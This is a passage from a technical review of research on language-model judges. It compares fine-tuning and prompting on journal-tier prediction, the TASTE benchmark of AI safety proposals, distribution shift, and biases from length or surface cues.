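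The judges had to name the tier after seeing only a pitch of 120 to 150 words, which another language model had extracted from the paper. The pitch described the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution, but not the results, authors or journal. One pitch described a study of whether listing video gaming on a résumé puts applicants at a disadvantage compared with listing volleyball.

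Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4.1-nano separately for each field. The training sets had 2,094 to 5,593 labelled pitches, and the loss was computed only on the tier label. Qwen3-4B took about an hour to train on one graphics processor. The test sets had 200 pitches per field (120 in management), all from papers published after June 2025. Each tier had the same number of pitches, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

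| Field | Training pitches | Best fine-tuned model | Same model before training | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5 | 31.5 | 33.5 |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 44.5 |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5 | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2 | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 |
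| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0 | 23.5 | 30.0 |

Fine-tuning improved all three models in every field, by an average of 35 points. The number of labels doesn't explain the differences between fields. Business and finance had nearly twice as many training pitches as psychology, but its best model scored 30 points lower.

### Experts and prompted models in management

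In management, Gong and colleagues also tested 11 leading chat models and two groups of people. The chat models received a rubric based on novelty and usefulness and averaged 31.1% accuracy. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38.8%. One group of people, 48 experts who were journal editors or editorial board members, averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it produced a winner. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, scored 59.2% on all 120 pitches.

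Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, few for a vote among four options, and more would probably have helped a little. When junior researchers were grouped into panels as small as the experts', their majority votes averaged 36.1%. The full panel of 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch, reached 40.8%.

A larger problem is that the survey asked the experts to rate the quality of the idea, but their accuracy depended on matching the journal's tier. An editor who rated an idea as dull would lose a point if a top journal had published it. The fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of cases to match the tier.

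The experts hardly agreed on exact tiers, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.05. They agreed somewhat better on the order of the pitches, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. They seem to have shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drawn the tier boundaries in different places.

### Ranking pitches and sorting them into tiers

The prompted models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 never used "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Gong and colleagues blame training on human preferences, which makes chat models lenient. The rubric's wording may have contributed, because it reserves "limited" for ideas that lack both novelty and usefulness, and few papers that have passed peer review would fit that description. The models also weren't told that a quarter of the pitches belonged in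 each tier.

A judge can rank pitches well and still score badly because it misplaces the boundaries between tiers. Suppose it ranks every pitch perfectly but calls the top half "exceptional" and the bottom half "strong". It labels only the exceptional pitches correctly, so it scores 25%, the same as guessing among four tiers. If asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, it would always be right.

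Gong and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 300 pairs of management pitches. GPT-5.2, which had scored 31.0% on the four tiers, chose the right pitch in 78.7% of pairs. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, although it had trained only on single pitches.

Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on tiers, so a fair comparison measures how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score each model covered. On tiers, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 covered 40% of that distance and GPT-5.2 covered 8%. On pairs, they covered 69% and 57% respectively. Much of fine-tuning's advantage on the four-tier test therefore seems to come from learning where the field draws the boundaries between tiers.

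A few examples from each tier might teach a prompted model much about where the boundaries lie. Gong and colleagues tried describing the boundaries more exactly, with a prompt that linked each tier to well-known lists of journals, but the fine-tuned models remained well ahead. Fine-tuning also taught more than boundaries, since it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on pairs by 8 points.

### Confidence and reasoning

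In every field, the fine-tuned models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong. The tenth of verdicts they were most confident about had an average accuracy of 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Gong and colleagues suggest that journals could act quickly on such verdicts and give the uncertain cases to people. The experts' own confidence did not reliably predict which of their ratings were right.

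Expected calibration error averaged 0.09 for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano and 0.63 for GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 was right on about 32% of pitches, so this error means it typically gave its chosen tier a probability of about 95%. But higher accuracy didn't always come with better calibration. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate model in management but had the worst calibration error of any fine-tuned model in any field, at 0.36.

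Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models that reasoned before choosing a tier. These models scored 40.3% in management, above the average for prompted models but well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the fine-tuned ones. Gong and colleagues conclude that this kind of judgement is hard to break down into steps. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extensive reasoning and 32.3% with none, across 1,520 pitches from all eight fields.

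The reward may account for part of the poor result. The model earned 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided that its reasoning and its final answer matched. Suppose it gives a pitch a 40% chance of being exceptional, 35% of being strong and 25% of being fair. The expected rewards for the two likeliest answers are

"exceptional": 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.505

"strong": 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.545

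The reward favours "strong", although "exceptional" is more likely to be right. The test gave no credit for near misses, so a model that learned to maximise this reward would lose accuracy on the test. SFT did not have this mismatch because it trained on the exact label.

### Shorter pitches, older labels and other fields

Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to 40 to 60 words to test whether the judges depended on details of the presentation. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model was slightly more accurate on pitches like those in its training data, but what it had learned depended much more on their form.

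Older decisions were still useful for training. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 46.7% after training on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and 58.3% after training on recent ones. The version trained on older papers rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to top journals becoming more selective. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, which could explain some of the difference in scores.

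Models trained only on management did poorly in the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% there, and the three smaller models averaged 32% to 33%. If the training had taught a general sense of what makes a good research idea, the models should have done better in those fields.

### Does a journal's tier measure quality?

Gong and colleagues treat the journal's tier as a proxy for quality. Where a paper is published also depends on how well the study was done and on luck with referees and editors, so a good idea may end up in a minor journal and a modest one in a top journal. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore make mistakes on this test.

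More seriously, a judge could learn to recognise journals by their subjects. In psychology, the limited tier includes journals on religion, ecology, and reproduction and infancy, while the fair tier includes journals on happiness and ageing. Two of the four exceptional journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research. A judge could do well by learning that pitches about happiness are usually "fair", without learning anything about merit.

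The economics results fit this explanation. The best model identified 74% of the fair pitches and 80% of the limited ones, but only 46% of the exceptional ones. When it answered "fair", it was right 97% of the time. It did well on fair pitches even though the middle tiers on a scale of quality should be the hardest to recognise, because a pitch there can be mistaken for a better or a worse one. The fair tier includes journals of economic history, health economics and population economics, whose subjects are easy to spot. The model called most of the exceptional pitches it missed "strong", and the journals in those two tiers cover much the same subjects.

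Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial cues revealed the tier, the models would have beaten chance before training. But a model can't link the subject of happiness to the "fair" tier until it is given labels. Shortening the pitches doesn't rule out this explanation either, because the subject is still clear from a short pitch. A better test would compare pitches on the same subject from journals in different tiers.

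On 77.5% of the 89 pitches with a clear expert vote, the experts, a combination of two fine-tuned models, or both chose the right tier. If their mistakes were independent, and the models were as accurate on these pitches as on all 120, the figure would be about 77%. The models were therefore apparently no more accurate on pitches the experts placed correctly than on the others. That would be surprising if the experts and the models were responding to the same qualities.

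### Choosing between AI safety proposals

TASTE, which Anthropic released in August 2026, collects judgements directly from researchers instead of relying on journals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

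Before these discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences held with "strong" confidence matched other researchers' preferences 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. So at least some of the disagreement was easy to put into words.

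The benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, and report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with one person's taste.

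The 19 models in the main test scored between 41% and 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but the best of 19 models that guessed independently would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is somewhat better evidence that it has skill at this task.

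Seven of the 19 models scored below chance (50%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Such a score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's taste is the opposite of the researchers', because four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and misjudging just one of them could lower a model's score by 11 points.

Disagreeing with researchers also doesn't prove that a model has poor research judgement. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured judgement by results. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding model ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts while using less than half as much computation for experiments. But those tasks have measurable outcomes, whereas a judge on TASTE must learn what a group of people would prefer.

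### A rubric, examples or both

Baig and colleagues asked the model to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher, and they tested four kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt had no rubric or examples. The second included the rubric the researchers had used, the third included examples, and the fourth included both.

The examples came from 30 of the 45 questions, and the test pairs came from the other 15. Baig and colleagues used three such splits to cover all 92 pairs. Each prompt contained 90 proposals of about 280 words each, with the researchers' scores, rankings and comments wherever their confidence was medium or strong. The table shows accuracy in percent for five models and the average for all 19.

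| Model | Zero-shot | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Average of 19 models | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 |

Adding examples to the rubric helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but hurt Opus 5. Baig and colleagues describe the effect as mixed and used the rubric alone for the benchmark. Across all 19 models, adding examples looked slightly helpful, raising accuracy for 12 and lowering it for six. But the average gain of 3 points amounts to only about three pairs, and every model saw the same pairs, so it could easily be chance.

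Baig and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found that many relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher liked. One model described a researcher who usually gave a 3, marked down proposals that relied on synthetic data, and saved the rare 4 mainly for concrete security measurements. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting because they would want a judge with general research taste to reason differently. Still, the prompt asked the model to predict that researcher's scores, and a crude rule might do that well. Testing this requires measuring the model's accuracy on new proposals.

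Some failures came from breaking a written rule, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. Under the rubric, the models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points on these pairs, although there were only 18 pairs.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' ratings of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty had little correlation with their own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12) but a moderate one with the researchers' (0.36 to 0.51). The models could apparently identify novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight. Learning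 a few weights from the labels, as *JudgeProfile* did for its 87 attributes, might correct this without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

### Do the weights have to learn an unwritten standard?

Gong and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions cannot convey a tacit standard, and that a judge has to learn it from past decisions. A model can train on those decisions or read them in a prompt, and they illustrate the same standard either way, so the conclusion does not imply that only fine-tuning can teach it.

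None of Gong and colleagues' prompted models saw any examples, so their results don't support that inference. They left examples out because a paper's tier also reflects its execution, writing and choice of referees, which would add noise to a prompt. The training labels contain the same noise, but thousands of labels can average much of it out. Ten examples are probably too few to do this, but several hundred might be enough. At roughly 200 tokens per pitch, 400 examples would take up 80,000 tokens. All 4,479 management pitches would take up about 900,000, which would fit in the longest context windows.

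Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of how many labels a noisy standard requires. The earlier estimate, 1/(2p − 1)² times as many as with perfect labels, depends on p, the probability that a label follows the standard, which nobody can observe directly when the standard is unwritten. But if two equally reliable experts choose between two options and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

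a = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging this gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², so the user needs about 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels as they would if the labels were perfect. That is about 17 times as many at the 53% agreement found before the TASTE discussions, and about 2.8 times as many at the 68% found for confident preferences after discussion. These numbers are very rough, because 53% is so close to chance that the true multiplier could be much larger. Confident preferences also made up fewer than a fifth of those collected after discussion, so getting each one took more than five preferences on average.

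This suggests a simpler reason why fine-tuning works well for unwritten standards. Labels for these standards tend to be noisy, so a judge needs a lot of them, and training on thousands of examples once is usually cheaper than putting them in every prompt. The advantage would then come from the number of labels, whether or not anyone could write the standard down. Exam scoring supports this view, because the markers had a written rubric and models fine-tuned on a thousand or more labels still beat a prompted model.

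GPT-4.1's improvement on pairs is the best evidence that training taught something hard to convey in a prompt. Misplaced tier boundaries can't affect a direct comparison, so the improvement can't have come from correcting them. But if the model mainly learned which subjects each tier's journals publish, a user could explain that in a paragraph of the prompt.

TASTE can't settle the question either, because Baig and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models. Their data might also be too limited for fine-tuning to work well. The researchers gave 1,071 overall scores to only 135 proposals, and many of the preferences those scores imply are unreliable. In *JudgeProfile*, fine-tuning on 256 preferences from each source barely helped.

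A direct test would give the same model 50, 500 and 5,000 of Gong and colleagues' pitches, once as training data and once in its prompt. It would use pairs matched by subject as well as tiers, to distinguish learning to rank from learning the tier boundaries. Until someone reports such a test, a user with thousands of past decisions has good reason to train on them, after checking that they reflect the standard the judge should learn. A user with a few dozen can start by having the experts discuss their disagreements, since the experts may find they can write down more of the standard than they thought.

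## Performance on cases unlike the examples

Whether a user fine-tunes a judge on past decisions or puts them in its prompt, the future cases it judges may differ from the past ones. Researchers call this distribution shift. The trivia judge could face four kinds. The quiz may add questions on subjects missing from the labelled examples. A newer chatbot may replace the old one and give wrong answers that are harder to spot. The organiser may adopt a new criterion, such as conciseness. The organiser may also want a new output format, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers.

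When the organiser changes the criterion or the format, they can write a new instruction, but this helps only if the judge still follows instructions. New questions and newer chatbots can make the judge less reliable without anyone noticing.

A judge may be less accurate on new cases because they are harder, rather than because it generalises badly. A good test therefore also measures the same model's accuracy on both sets of cases without training.

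### Is a fine-tuned judge only a classifier?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argue that fine-tuning turns a general model into a task-specific classifier, which can do little except map one kind of input to one set of labels. They found that fine-tuned judges match or beat GPT-4 on test sets built like the judges' training data, but fall behind it on other test sets. The fine-tuned judges also favour responses that merely look good, can't judge a single named aspect of a response, and gain nothing from better prompts.

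Huang and colleagues tested four open judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM each have 7 billion weights and compare two responses. Auto-J has 13 billion and can compare two responses or score one. Prometheus, also with 13 billion, scores one response at a time. The training labels came from GPT-4 for JudgeLM and Prometheus, from GPT-3.5 for PandaLM, and from people for Auto-J. The table shows each judge's results on all four test sets. For the first three, which contain pairs, it shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. For the last, which contains single responses, it shows the correlation with the reference scores.

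| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, shown both responses | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus, scoring one at a time | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

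Only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4 on its own test. GPT-4 had produced the labels for that test, so Prometheus had learned to predict GPT-4's earlier scores better than a later version of GPT-4 did. JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about 3 points of GPT-4 on their own tests, and PandaLM was 7 points behind.

The output format explains much of the worst failure, which was Prometheus's result on JudgeLM's test. Prometheus got 24.6% right when it had to choose between two responses, but 54.2% when it scored each response separately and the higher score won. Judges trained on pairs did better on one another's tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. All four judges did poorly on conversations with several turns, getting 49% to 55% right compared with GPT-4's 67%.

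Huang and colleagues asked the judges to assess single aspects of responses, namely factual accuracy, toxicity and safety. At spotting made-up answers to questions, Auto-J scored 58.3%, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 47.9% and GPT-4 72.5%. Naming the aspect in the prompt did not help Auto-J, which scored 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost the ability to follow instructions. But a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy at choosing the safer of two responses from 71.8% to 86.9%, which contradicts their conclusion.

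When asked to explain before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both answered in their usual form instead. Adding two to four demonstrations to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6% and hardly affected PandaLM. However, demonstrations also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so a judge's failure to benefit from them is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. Their failure to explain first is better evidence, because asking for an explanation first raised the accuracy of both GPT models.

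Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that returned only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size. On JudgeLM's test, they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the inputs were too long for it. The three models' verdicts resembled one another much more than GPT-4's.

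These results show that a small classifier can learn most of what there is to learn from the training data. They aren't evidence that the larger model lost its other abilities during training, because models trained on the same labels should give similar verdicts whether or not they keep those abilities.

### The same model before and after training

GPT-4 is presumably much larger than these judges and trained on far more data, which could explain its lead on unfamiliar tests. Mosbach and colleagues found that a similar mismatch in size had made fine-tuning look worse than prompting in earlier studies. The judges also differ in base model, size, training data and source of labels. Huang and colleagues don't report how the base models did on the same tests before fine-tuning, so a judge that does poorly may have lost an ability during fine-tuning or never had it.

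Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared an image judge before and after fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 33,500 labelled examples from six datasets. Each example asked for one of two verdicts on a single image, such as whether it was safe. Fine-tuning raised macro-F1 on the familiar safety task from 72.8 to 89.5. But when asked which of two images was safer, the original model scored 73.1 and the fine-tuned one 49.4, about the same as guessing. When the task was to choose the image that better matched a text, the score fell from 59.4 to 55.8 after fine-tuning.

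In this case fine-tuning did remove an ability, because the comparison was between the same model before and after fine-tuning. The pairs came from a new dataset and had a new format, but the model handled both changes before it was fine-tuned. Training on six datasets didn't prevent this loss, perhaps because all six used the same format.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing out its reasoning and reaching the right verdict. This version scored 82.2 on the safety pairs and 60.6 on the matching pairs, better than the untrained model on both. On the familiar safety task it scored 85.2, below the SFT judge's 89.5. Wu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the better generalisation, but the SFT judge learned to give only labels, so the written reasoning could also explain the difference.

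Some developers train judges on more than one format. Tiwari notes that Prometheus 2 can score single responses and rank pairs, using criteria that the user writes. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds most specialised judges too limited for general use but describes Prometheus 2 as comparatively flexible.

Huang and colleagues propose using a fine-tuned judge for familiar cases and sending the rest to a stronger model. They decide which cases to send by entropy, which measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible tokens:

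entropy = −Σ p ln p

A verdict with 99% probability on "accept" and 1% on "reject" has an entropy of 0.06, while a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67. The method averages entropy over the tokens in the judge's output and subtracts the base model's entropy, although the subtraction made little difference in tests.

Sending GPT-4 the half of the cases JudgeLM was less confident about raised average accuracy on four tests from JudgeLM's 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so a little over half of the improvement came from using GPT-4 and the rest from choosing which cases to send.

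### Responses from newer models

Singh and colleagues studied how long a fine-tuned judge stays useful as the models it evaluates improve. They trained judges on 70,000 pairs of responses to competition mathematics problems. One set came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the other from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Both sets used the same problems, and no judge saw responses from its own base model.

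The study compared SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, with GPT-4o as the teacher model. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems that did not appear in training. A judge had to choose the right response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Trained on older responses, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
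|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT and DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT and DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on older responses was less accurate on newer ones, but so were the untrained base models. Without training, Llama fell from 30.8% to 27.8%, Ministral from 33.8% to 29.1% and Mistral from 40.8% to 38.0%. The average drop was 3.5 points for the untrained models and 3.6 points for the trained judges, including those that used DPO alone. Singh and colleagues conclude that the trained judges generalise poorly to stronger models, but the newer responses were evidently harder to judge, and training on older ones had not noticeably increased the drop in accuracy.

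Comparing judges trained on newer responses with judges trained on older ones is a better way to measure what the older data lacked. Training on newer responses raised accuracy on newer responses by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the methods that used DPO. But judges trained on older responses still did far better than untrained ones. On newer responses, Mistral 24B scored 38.0% untrained and 65.2% after SFT and DPO on older responses.

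Judges trained on newer responses did about as well on older responses as judges trained on the older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge with the new one, even if some older chatbots are still in use.

Updating an existing judge worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained by DPO on older responses and trained them for one more pass on newer responses. On new problems, this raised accuracy on newer responses by at most 3.3 points, while training from scratch on newer responses raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points. However, training from scratch had an advantage because it used three passes over the newer responses instead of one. Singh and colleagues still see the update as a balanced compromise because it partly preserved performance on older responses.

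The effect of newer responses also depended on the subject. In a similar experiment with exam questions from 14 fields, trained judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer responses.

### New questions

To isolate the effect of new problems, Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new responses to problems from the training data with their accuracy on responses to problems they had never seen. Judges trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, were 2.8 to 10.2 points less accurate on the unseen problems. Judges trained with SFT alone ranged from 4.7 points less accurate to 0.6 points more accurate. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by less than 2 points, so the unseen problems were not much harder.

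The judges may have learned the answers to the training problems, since each training pair shows which response is correct. If a problem comes up again, the judge can look for that answer without checking the working. A test that reuses these problems would then overstate the judge's ability, even if every response in it was new.

Combining SFT with DPO worked better here than SFT alone, even though its scores fell more on new problems, because SFT alone had taught the judges less. After training on newer responses, Mistral 24B scored 81.3% on familiar problems and 71.1% on new ones with the combined method, compared with 50.1% and 47.7% with SFT alone.

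### What a model can infer from the same data

Singh and colleagues didn't put labelled pairs in a prompt, so their results can't show whether a prompted judge would perform better under these shifts. Two studies compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same data, but neither involved judging.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model could draw conclusions from invented facts, which it couldn't already know. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing the facts or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt included only a random eighth of the documents.

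One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some, the training data always gave the name before the description, for example by stating that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Others appeared in both orders. The test gave descriptions of celebrities from the first group and asked the model to choose the right name from four options. With the training documents in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the question, it chose names that had followed a description elsewhere in the training data.

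Prompting also did better than fine-tuning on reversed comparisons between nonsense words. After reading that "femp" are more dangerous than "glon", the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Prompting's lead was smaller here than with the celebrities, but it was large on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp.

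The differences between fine-tuning and prompting narrowed on a larger set of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. For example, if the training data include the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact could help the model connect eagles with birds. Prompting was still better overall, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

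Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each statement, and to infer what followed from each document when combined with the others. With these inferences added to the training data, fine-tuning performed nearly as well as prompting, and often better. The original documents already implied all the added material, but fine-tuning on those documents alone had not made use of it.

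Ghosh and colleagues got a different result with their invented languages. They taught a model one grammar, then tested it on five others that differed from the first by one to five rules. Fine-tuning and prompting scored about the same, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. Despite the similar scores, they recommend prompting for unfamiliar cases because it leaves the model's general knowledge intact.

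The two results are compatible because only Lampinen and colleagues' tests could be answered from the material provided. The right answers followed from the documents, and the prompted model was better at working them out. Neither method could have learned the new grammar in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, because the training strings didn't show which rules would change.

Both studies may underestimate how well prompting works on ordinary text. Ghosh and colleagues found that a prompted Qwen model did worst when the strings used tokens it had rarely seen in its original training, while fine-tuning was less sensitive to the choice of tokens. In preliminary tests by Lampinen and colleagues, prompting also did worse when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and Ghosh and colleagues tested only base models, so neither study covers a range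 of chat models.

### From facts and grammars to verdicts

A judge's labelled examples usually pair a case with a verdict, and each new case needs the same kind of verdict. The judge doesn't have to reverse its examples or chain them together, so Lampinen and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence here. Ordinary text classification is closer to judging, and fine-tuning has generalised well on it. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated part of Mosbach and colleagues' experiment, in which models judge whether one sentence implies another, fine-tuning generalised better than prompting.

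Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found good transfer between datasets for the same task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples from one dataset and tested it on others. The fine-tuned models consistently beat the original model at detecting paraphrases and at deciding whether one sentence implies another, even when the original was given up to seven in-context examples. At classifying the sentiment of reviews, the best fine-tuned models only matched the original. These results show that fine-tuning can generalise, but not that it uses labels better, because it had far more of them.

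Lampinen and colleagues' findings matter more when a verdict depends on combining several pieces of information. Suppose one rule in a company's policy says that medical claims need a source, and another says that a personal blog is not a source. To reject a medical claim that cites only a blog, the judge must combine the two rules. A model with the policy in its prompt may do this more reliably than one fine-tuned on the policy's text. Nobody in these studies tested such a case, but it resembles the syllogisms.

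A user could also add examples inferred from existing labels to a judge's training data. For pairs, the simplest method is to swap the two responses and the verdict, which adds a correct example without any new labelling. Other inferences are riskier. A model might infer from a label that accepts "Fleming" for "Alexander Fleming" that any surname is enough, and write fifty more examples on that basis. If the organiser accepts only unambiguous surnames, some of those examples will teach the judge the wrong rule.

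### Misleading cues

A judge can also fail on new cases because it learned an accidental feature of the examples, such as the length of the accepted answers. It will then do well on test cases with the same pattern and badly on cases without it.

Schoch and Ji (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* that both fine-tuning and prompting can teach a model this kind of shortcut. For seven two-label classification tasks, they chose the shortest texts as examples of one label and the longest as examples of the other. They gave five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights either 16 of these examples in a prompt or 200 as training data, then sorted the test cases into six groups by length. With both methods, accuracy fell on cases whose length didn't match the pattern in the examples, such as long texts whose correct label had short examples.

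In prompts, the bias usually appeared at about eight examples and grew stronger with more, up to 32, the most tested. Adding examples can therefore make a prompted judge worse if they all share the same accidental pattern. On one task, a difference of about three words between the average lengths for the two labels was enough to cause some bias. Model size had no consistent effect, although no model in that comparison had more than 6.7 billion weights.

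Users can easily check their own examples for this problem. In the eight trivia examples, the accepted and rejected answers both average 2.5 words. Without "The Loire or the Rhône", the rejected answers would average 1.7 words, and a longer set with the same imbalance might teach the judge to favour longer answers. Patterns such as a confident tone are harder to find by counting.

Demonstrations can also correct a bias from fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji gave the biased models 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, and the length bias largely disappeared from the results they highlight. Demonstrations with the opposite pattern worked less well, because the models then learned the opposite bias. Random demonstrations help only if their source dataset doesn't contain the misleading pattern.

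A response's appearance can also mislead a judge. Huang and colleagues tested their four judges on pairs in which the worse response looked better, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. The judges chose the right response 17% to 47% of the time across four sets of such pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Guessing would give 50%, so appearance must have swayed the judges towards the wrong responses. Without results for the base models, it's unclear whether fine-tuning caused the bias.

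*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and a related method, KTO, on artificial tasks with weak or strong misleading patterns. Strong patterns often, but not always, lowered performance. No method was best on every task, though SFT did comparatively well on complex tasks with a lot of context.

### Demonstrations and other tasks after fine-tuning

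Yang and colleagues found that adding demonstrations often doesn't help a fine-tuned judge adjust when the cases change. On data like their training data, their fine-tuned models gained little from demonstrations and often did worse with them, whereas the original Llama 2 generally improved as they added more. Demonstrations clearly still affected Schoch and Ji's fine-tuned models, which had trained on only 200 examples instead of thousands. A lightly trained judge may therefore be easier to adjust through its prompt, although no experiment here tested this by varying the amount of training.

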